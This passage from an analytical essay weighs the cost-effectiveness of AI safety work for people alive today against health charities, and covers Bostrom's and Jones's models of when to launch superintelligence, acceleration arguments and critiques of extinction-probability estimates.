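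Lewis estimates that one year of the project would lower that year's risk by about 1.3 in a million, which saves about 330,000 life-years at around $3,000 each. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the cost ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is presumably so far above $3,000 because the cost per life-year is very high in the cases where the money achieves little.

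A malaria charity that saves a child for $5,000 buys 70 life-years at about $70 each. Lewis's mean estimate for reducing extinction risk is $9,200 per life-year, around 130 times as much. He concluded that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be the best use of money for someone who counts only existing people. But he still thought it a good use, because health systems in rich countries often pay more than $9,200 for a year of life.

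Lewis considered his inputs cautious by the standards of people who worked on these risks, and the result changes in proportion to them. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10% over the century, ten times Lewis's figure for all causes. Using Ord's figure would lower the mean cost to $920. If $1 billion a year also removed 10% of the risk instead of 1%, the cost would be $92, not much more than the malaria charity's. Lewis points out that people who get a better result this way disagree with him mostly about the facts, and hardly at all about whether future people matter.

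Lewis's estimate applies to a single year's spending in 2018. For a presentist, the same project would be worth less if it started in 2028, since fewer of the people who count would still be alive to benefit. Lewis also thought the danger was probably lower in 2018 than it would be later, which makes the problem worse.

The benefit to people alive today shrinks quickly the later dangerous AI arrives. Suppose everyone lives to exactly 80 and there are equal numbers of people of every age. People alive today then have an average of 40 years left. Counting those who have died as having none left, the average falls to 22.5 years after 20 years and to less than six after 50. A donor who expects dangerous AI around 2030 can therefore mostly ignore this effect, but one who expects it in the 2070s should conclude that safety work does little for people alive today.

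The loss is much smaller for a necessitarian, who also counts many of the people born in the meantime. Lewis still expects an ageing world population to reduce the benefit somewhat, because older victims have fewer years to lose.

### Lifland's table

The forecaster Eli Lifland reached much more favourable figures in August 2022. Several popular essays had claimed that existential risk deserves priority even if future people do not count. Lifland doubted this and roughly estimated the cost of saving a life, counting only people already alive.

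| Type of work | Lifland's estimated cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 for the equivalent of one human life |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. He was not sure whether this meant one percentage point or 1% of the risk, and chose the second, which is smaller. He guessed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. If the starting risk is Ord's 10%, a 1% cut lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an expected 8 million of the world's 8 billion people, at $375 per life.

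On these figures, AI work saves lives 12 times more cheaply than health charities. Much of that advantage disappears once we account for when the catastrophe would happen. Ord's 10% covers a whole century. If the danger is the same every year, people alive today would lose less than 11 years each on average in a catastrophe, using the simplified population above. Lifland's $3 billion would then buy life-years at about $35 each, compared with $64 for a charity that saves a child for $4,500. AI work would still be cheaper, but by less than a factor of two. Its advantage would be larger if most of the danger lies in the next 20 years.

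Lifland's figures imply that $1 billion would cut AI risk by about 0.033 percentage points, 14 times the 0.0024 points needed to break even. Lewis's figures imply that it would cut the risk from all causes by 0.00013 points, nearly 20 times too little. In Jones's baseline model, the first $1 billion would cut AI risk by about 0.00001 points, some 200 times too little. All three figures are assumptions, and the choice among them affects the comparison far more than whether GiveWell's true cost per life saved is $3,500 or $5,500.

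The pandemic row shows how much judgement went into the table. Lifland found a paper whose figures implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, but he used a number a hundred times lower because the paper described its estimate as conservative.

A reader objected to the range for existential risk in general, which came from a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-percentage-point cut in the risk. Such a cut saves 800,000 people in expectation, at a price of $125 to $1,250 per life. But the proposal was about how much a funder should be willing to pay, and it contained no evidence that anyone could reduce the risk at that price. Similarly, a GiveWell rule to fund only charities that save a life for $500 would not create any such charities. The reader also suspected that the proposed price already reflected the value of future people, which Lifland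 was trying to leave out.

The person who proposed the fund replied that its projects could still save existing people more cheaply than health charities do. He accepted a moderate reduction in the estimate, because some of the projects he favoured would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe but would not save most of the people alive when it struck. His reply does not answer the main objection, which is that the first row of the table is a target. The $375 for AI at least began as an estimate of what money could achieve, even if nobody had tested it.

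Lifland described all his numbers as rough. He thought that if future people do not count, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the best alternatives, give or take a factor of 10 or even 100. Ranking it far above them probably requires caring about future people.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Few people have published better figures since. In the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), the grantmaker Claire Zabel attributed this partly to how quickly estimates of what AI safety work achieves go out of date. A research method can come into fashion and go out again within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its influence after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can use studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, including one that took eight years.

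*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, compares becoming a safety researcher with earning money to give to GiveWell's charities. It finds that one more researcher does as much good as a donor who gives $5.1 million a year.

This is weak evidence. The student later admitted attributing a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe to a group of forecasters whose real figure was 25%, and citing a forecast that does not exist. The student now recommends the calculation only to illustrate what sceptical assumptions imply. The calculation also relies on a guess, from a forum comment, that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk.

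The $5.1 million also counts about 90 billion people, most of whom have not been born. Counting only the 8 billion alive today reduces it to about $450,000 a year. Few graduates could give that much, so on these inputs a career in AI safety would still look good for someone with the ability. A donor could not conclude from this that AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets, because the calculation compares a researcher's work with what that person could otherwise earn and give away.

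### Whether the case needs longtermism

The blogger Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), one of the essays Lifland set out to check, argues that people who worry about AI rarely need to mention the distant future. Alexander cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On that timeline, unaligned AI could kill most readers under 50, along with everyone they know. Telling them this is simpler than first persuading them to care about people in the year 30,000.

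Alexander also thinks that longtermists and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years would nearly always choose the same projects. He had to invent an example in which they would disagree, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse. That chance is worth 7,000 existing lives, which health charities could save for about $30 million. Someone who counts only living people should refuse to pay more than that for the project, while a longtermist would pay far more. He doubts that this choice would come up in practice. Nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities, he wrote, and $30 million would probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

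Lifland questioned that last step. Paying $30 million to cut the risk by one in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion to cut it by 0.01 percentage points. That is only three times the proposed fund's upper limit, so safety projects could easily turn out to be no better. He also did not accept that small probabilities can be ignored because they are hard to calculate. A day of an ordinary safety researcher's work presumably changes the risk by less than one in a million, and the researcher still has to decide whether to do it.

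Alexander replied that most people do not choose causes by comparing costs per life-year. If they were asked whether to prevent their own deaths and those of everyone they love, or to give chickens bigger cages, they would not start calculating. He added that he was concerned because he felt human extinction would be especially bad, even compared with billions of deaths. That concession helps Lifland, since someone who feels this way cares about more than the deaths of people alive today.

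In a separate reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, accepted that people who care about the near term and those who care about the long term might currently favour the same work, though he doubted it. He expected any agreement to be fragile, because it could end as more money reached the field or the evidence changed. He added that people who saw AI as important only because of its effects on themselves might decide that the benefits outweighed the danger and try to speed up AI development.

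The argument resumed in March 2025, when Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the career-advice organisation would concentrate on AGI and do little or no new research on careers in unrelated areas. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible and thought too few people were working on the risks. The version on its website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), gave the looser date of "within the next decade". The organisation described its goal as doing the most good "over the long term", so it was not claiming that benefits to people alive today were enough to justify the change.

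A forum user called zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time and mostly accepted longtermism, expressed disappointment in a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours. zdgroff argued that anyone choosing impartially among causes seems to need longtermism to put existential risk first, and may even need "fanatical" views, which let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide everything. Other readers disagreed and cited Alexander. One of them, Greg Colbourn, said that trying to stop AI from killing everyone in the near future was neither longtermist nor fanatical.

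zdgroff replied that work on existential risk could be worth more than the next dollar of public spending without any appeal to future people, but that showing it was worth more than the best work on global health or animal welfare would require longtermism. Much of the disagreement came from confusing these two comparisons. Colbourn was defending the claim that the danger deserves serious effort, which zdgroff had never denied.

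One reader did answer zdgroff on cost, suggesting that a campaign to pause AI development might give the world extra time for a few billion dollars a year, or around $1 per QALY. That would be 70 times cheaper than the malaria charity. But the figure assumes that the money would secure the pause and that everyone would otherwise have died that year. If the chance that both are true is below about 1 in 70, the malaria charity is better value. The reader gave no evidence for either assumption.

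Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, granted that the new strategy might rest on a wrong estimate of the size of the AI risk or of other problems. She agreed that the announcement did not fully make the case, but she was glad that the organisation was acting on what its staff believed. 80,000 Hours also said in the announcement that not everyone who wants a high-impact career should work on AI, so someone who rejects longtermism could take its career advice seriously and still give money to GiveWell.

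### Suspicious convergence

Some people who first supported AI safety for the sake of future generations now say it is also the best cause for people alive today. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis explains why such claims deserve suspicion. He imagines Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor tells him that she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

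It would be a remarkable coincidence if Oliver were right, because even when two qualities tend to go together, the same option seldom comes first on both. Fast servers tend to do well at tennis, but the player with the fastest serve is rarely the champion. Many others serve nearly as fast, and one of them is likely to be better at the rest of the game. Specialisation also makes it less likely that one option will come first on both, as when a runner trains for speed at the expense of throwing.

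The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two qualities are closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest. The last two conditions might hold for AI. The same catastrophe would kill people alive today and prevent later generations from existing, and some researchers think AI is far more dangerous than anything else. So it would not be surprising if AI safety did well on both views. It is harder to believe that AI safety comes first on both, because health charities exist to help the living as cheaply as possible, and few people would fund them mainly to prevent extinction.

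A change in someone's moral assumptions should change some of their recommendations. If a longtermist stops counting future people, refuges for a few thousand survivors should lose nearly all their appeal, and dangers in the 2070s should matter much less than dangers in the next decade. Someone who still recommends exactly the same projects may have looked only for new reasons to support them.

Suspicion of bias does not show that a conclusion is false. Lewis thinks Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver, since his arguments may contain something useful. In two of Lewis's examples, the possible bias favors the other side, with supporters of global poverty or animal charities claiming that these are still the best choice even if the far future matters most. He admits that he once argued this way for global poverty work.

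### How AGI would affect the value of health charities

The comparison so far has used a fixed cost of about $5,000 to save a life through a health charity. Someone who expects AGI soon should reconsider that figure too. A child saved this year might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later. Or AI might help eliminate malaria so quickly that the child would soon have been protected without the donation.

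The student assumes a 71.3% chance that AGI does not arrive in the period considered, in which case the donation keeps its full value, and a 28.5% chance that AGI arrives and goes well, in which case the student guesses that the donation keeps 10% of its value. In the remaining 0.2% of cases there is a catastrophe, and a two-year-old who would have lived another 58 years lives only two more. On average the donation keeps 74% of its value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400.

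Higher probabilities of AGI make the discount larger. With a 50% chance that AGI arrives soon and goes well and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the donation would keep about 45% of its value, and the cost would rise to nearly $9,000. The break-even for AI work would fall by more than half. This helps the case for AI safety, but the effect is small compared with the differences between Lewis's assumptions and Lifland's.

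Expecting AGI also changes which health programmes look best. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (Cook, 2022) argues for moving some money from programmes whose benefits take many years to ones that work immediately. Deworming children is a slow programme, since much of the hoped-for benefit is higher income in adulthood. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* suggests that deworming becomes less attractive if AI is about to make economies grow extremely fast. Malaria medicine, by contrast, protects a child in the same season, and GiveWell's main fund commits donations within six months of receiving them.

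Some donors conclude that they should give to health charities sooner. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who felt unable to contribute to AI safety, favoured giving now because there will be nobody to help in 2040 if superintelligence goes badly, and people will not need the help much if it goes well. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, writing in a personal capacity, took a similar view in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* (2022). The employee thought that AGI would affect the distribution of nets once it arrived, but that the right thing to do until then was to keep protecting people from malaria.

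The adjustment could also go in the other direction. A commenter on Cook's essay points out that if a safe superintelligence is coming soon, keeping people alive until it arrives could be worth far more than usual, because the superintelligence might then save them from whatever would have killed them later. A cheap bed net that lasts only one year might be enough. On that assumption, a child who survives malaria this year could gain much more than 70 years of life, and the health charities would be more cost-effective than GiveWell estimates.

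## The argument that people alive today gain from faster AI development

If a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could help people live much longer, everyone alive today has a stake in when it arrives.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs the benefits of getting superintelligence sooner against the risk of catastrophe, counting only people who already exist. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom points out that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will also die, most within a few decades.

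He therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and thinks it is a mistake to compare it to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table, but the disease will be fatal without surgery, and a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for so long that the patient dies first.

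### Launching now or never

Bostrom first considers only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

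If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the model assumes that success would give people another 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to the 40 they have left, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom calls 1,400 conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But no treatment that stops ageing exists yet, and in the simple model even a small chance of one raises the threshold a lot. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves their lifespans unchanged. After a successful launch, they would live another 176 years on average, so launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 77%. If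 the chance is only 1%, the threshold is still 25%.

Bostrom has told critics that it would be misleading to take this model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable, because it shows only what would raise average lifespan.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If superintelligence would have saved all 62 million, a one-year delay must cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to save as many people as die because of it. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough. If the risk starts below 0.76%, a one-year delay can't lower it by enough.

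The calculation assumes that people who die during the delay lose as much as the victims of an extinction would. That makes sense if all of them would otherwise have lived for centuries. But if superintelligence would add ten years to each life, the 62 million people who die during the delay would lose ten years each, or 620 million life-years in total. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose an average of 50 years each, or 410 billion life-years. The break-even reduction in extinction risk then falls to 0.15 percentage points, so people who expect AI to improve medicine but not to end ageing should accept a delay in return for a much smaller gain in safety.

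Safety research that causes no delay becomes more valuable if superintelligence can extend life. For people with 40 years left to live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds an expected 0.4 years each. The same cut adds 14 years each if a successful launch of superintelligence would give them 1,400 years. Anyone convinced that superintelligence could greatly extend life therefore has a strong reason to fund safety research as well as to worry about delay.

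### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage every year as safety research advances. People who launch after t years can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second term multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years of life that follow.

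Waiting is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is greater than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. It is then best to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5%, wait eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, a wait of 1.7 years is long enough. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes, but if the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, it is best never to launch.

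Bostrom then adds other things that people care about. His formulas give the following results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discounting, and life is twice as good after a successful launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
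| The same, and extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

With discounting, a year of life counts for less the further away it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as 33 and the 40 years as 18, so people have much less to gain from the gamble and should wait longer.

A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry. It also means that discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life sooner. In the third row, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7. But even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, people in this example should still wait while the risk is above 34%, because waiting makes them more likely to reach that life.

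The last row takes into account that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. An extra decade seems to matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics, which can provide little evidence about lives that last for centuries.

These models probably overstate the harm of short delays. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average of 40 years left, but about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the real number. The simplified population from the comparison with health charities, where everyone lives to exactly 80, has the same average, but fewer people die early on. With that population, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year rises from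 eight months to about six years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for the first few weeks or months after AGI arrives, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that.

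In his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year in the first of these periods, 25% a year in the second, and 5% or 10% a year in the third. Under the simple rule for waiting, developers should hold back a finished system while its risk is above 2% in the first period and above 8% in the second. Once progress slows to 5% a year, they should hold it back only if the risk is above 32%. A short pause just after AGI arrives is therefore worthwhile even if the risk is fairly low, but a long one makes sense only if the risk stays very high.

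In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces the risk by only 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives, so waiting a year then achieves less than waiting a year just after it arrives. In many of these scenarios, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would and use some of the time saved for a pause before launch.

Developers could also use test results to decide how long to pause. In one of Bostrom's models, they test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals the remaining risk. A system with a 90% risk fails most of its tests, so developers keep working on it, while one that keeps passing can launch early. Such tests cannot easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to postpone a launch when a system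 fails.

The strategy requires someone to be able to pause development at the right moment. A leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but Bostrom estimates such leads at a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but the ban might push development into military programmes or never be lifted. Some countries might cheat on an international agreement. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

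The two halves of the strategy may also conflict. Competition is a large part of why developers move quickly towards AGI, and Bostrom acknowledges that it leaves the leading developer less room to pause.

### Extra income and extra years

Most of the gain in Bostrom's models comes from longer lives. Jones also considered economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone.

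Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% annual risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain from AI, so people should use it. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should shut the AI down immediately.

As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the value of an extra dollar halves each time income doubles, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If that value falls by three-quarters each time, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

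In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits from AI.

| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when income doubles | 10% annual growth | 10% annual growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
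|---|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| Three-quarters | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Seven-eighths | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. On that assumption, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that any income could provide, and ordinary growth would supply part of the rest anyway. The gain from living longer has no such limit. A person who lives for 200 years instead of 100 gets an extra century of wellbeing, so doubling the length of life justifies a much larger risk.

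Jones includes people who will be born later, but his figures would be the same if he counted only existing people and discounted their future wellbeing by 1% a year.

His model does not allow for waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Houlden's ‘The AI Dilemma’ (2024) summarizes and extends the paper, and also considers pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results, and the corrected version shows a pause is best in some cases.

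### Barnett's case for acceleration

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett cites Jones in arguing that people alive today have good reason to want faster AI development. Barnett argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine. If AI arrives years or decades later, many people will die before they can benefit. He thinks acceleration is the more sensible choice for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%. In his view, people who oppose it for their own sake would need to be unusually averse to risk or think AI is very likely to kill everyone, with a probability of perhaps more than 50%.

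Barnett also questions whether the interests of future generations should override the benefits to people alive today. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nothing of value behind, but AIs that replaced humans might build a civilisation of their own. If their lives mattered as much as ours, human extinction would still be a disaster for the people who died, but much of the future's value could survive. That depends on whether such AIs would have experiences that matter morally, which nobody knows.

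Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk it would remove, so the 15% figure is a poor guide. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a year of research to remove a tenth of it should want to wait. That would cut the risk by one percentage point, and a cut of 0.76 points is enough to offset the year's deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them. At a risk of 15%, the research would need to remove only about a twentieth of the risk to break even. Barnett's conclusion is right for people who think a delay would achieve less than that.

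### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out much of what people care about. Häggström guesses that hardly any ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey showing what people would accept.

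Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later, safer launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out. But these wishes concern only people already alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after they die.

Even a moderate wish for humanity to survive could change the best launch date a great deal. If the risk from launching AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after eight months in Bostrom's simplest timing model, when the risk is still 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait nearly 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

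Barnett doubts that most people care so much about humanity's survival. He argues that if they did, they would save far more of their income for future generations instead of spending it on themselves and their children. But ordinary savings do little to prevent extinction, so someone could care a great deal about humanity's survival and still see no reason to save for it.

People also differ in how long they can wait. A healthy 20-year-old will probably still be alive in 2040, while an 80-year-old probably will not. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner.

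Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would disagree, because on that view an early launch endangers the young and offers the old very little. Bostrom answers that people may see little point in living past 70 only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

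Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. The lack of consent seriously weakens the comparison with surgery, because patients decide about their own operations, whereas a few companies or governments would take this risk for everyone. People who die during a delay may not have consented to it either, but that is a reason to give them a say in the decision, not to leave it to the developers.

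### Killing many to extend the lives of a few

Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction in his models can also be read as the share of humanity that would die. Critics have used this to argue that the bargain is horrible. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would reject that plan. The gamble is even worse than the plan if we care at all about humanity's future, because the plan would leave nearly 250 million survivors who could have descendants. Jones's model likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. He says many people think the two should not count equally, which could mean accepting less risk.

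Bostrom has replied that his later models include some factors that the simplest one omits, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Even a fair lottery would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some people would object to that outcome in itself.

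The first reply only partly answers the objection. With the 50% starting risk used earlier, the risk at the best launch date is still 15% to 25%, or an expected 1.2 to 2 billion deaths. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI development, but it does much less to justify executives launching a system that they believe has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

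Bostrom's models also leave out outcomes worse than death. If the people who controlled a superintelligence used it to oppress everyone else, the victims might be better off dying than living for centuries. Longer lives could therefore increase the harm from developing superintelligence as well as the benefit.

### Whether AI would soon end ageing

Superintelligence might take a long time to stop people ageing, or might never do so. Bostrom himself expects that AI systems just short of AGI would not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take time to reach the whole world. He thinks superintelligence would speed up medical research enormously, but companies and health services would still have to test, make and distribute the treatments.

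A long wait for medical treatments would not by itself defeat his argument. If the treatments reached people 20 years after a successful launch, the now-or-never threshold would fall only from 97% to about 95%. Delaying the launch by a year would still mean another year's worth of deaths, because the treatments would arrive a year later however long they took.

The argument for faster development is much weaker if most people would never get the treatments that superintelligence makes possible. If superintelligence would have saved only a quarter of the 62 million people who die each year, a one-year delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.19 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

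People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which we become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than would die during a ten-year wait now, and it might be best to wait until the risk was very small. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he thinks it more plausible if AGI is decades away. In a later discussion, he agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. Someone who wants people alive today to live longer could therefore fund that research instead of trying to speed up AGI.

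### Bostrom's own view

Häggström suspects that Bostrom has given himself an easy defense. If critics call his conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Policymakers may still treat the paper as advice, a prospect Häggström finds frightening. He also thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

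Bostrom has since said that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible moral view, and that it is worth examining separately, just as his earlier papers examined what follows if future generations count. He adds that governments already act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. The paper states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

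## The objection that the probabilities are guesses

The calculations so far rely on judgements such as Ord's 10% risk from AGI, Jones's 1% and Lifland's assumption about what $3 billion would achieve.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such numbers. They accept that people can assign probabilities to events that have never happened, but say nobody has given a good enough reason to believe any particular figure for human extinction from AI. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence before taking the figure seriously.

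### What would justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, calculate the answer from a reliable model, or point to a good record of past forecasts.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For extinction from AI, there are no similar cases. People have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but these comparisons don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far would not help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few to establish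 a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

Models work well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable model for AI. Some estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. Even if they are right, we would still not know whether people could control AGI.

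The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Someone who has often been right about elections deserves some trust about the next one, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that this skill carries over to AI catastrophes. They also think a record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G never goes below 1%. G would therefore put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. They calculate that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic scoring rule, a common measure of accuracy.

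This overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So we could in principle find out whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. But few people have made that many forecasts of rare events, and a good score on other dangers might still be weak evidence that someone's forecasts about AI are accurate.

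Without past cases, a model or a relevant record, forecasters can rely only on their own judgement, which varies widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the guesses are generally too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule may also push estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so anyone unsure between a lower number and a higher one has a reason to choose the higher. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons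 aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but a list of only upward biases is weak evidence that the true risk is lower than forecasters think.

### Who needs a number they can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these numbers partly on grounds of legitimacy. They think a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it banned companies from releasing AI models openly, it would have to explain why they should make that sacrifice, and a 3% estimate from some forecasters would be a weak explanation.

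People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that term for people who put it about a thousand times lower.

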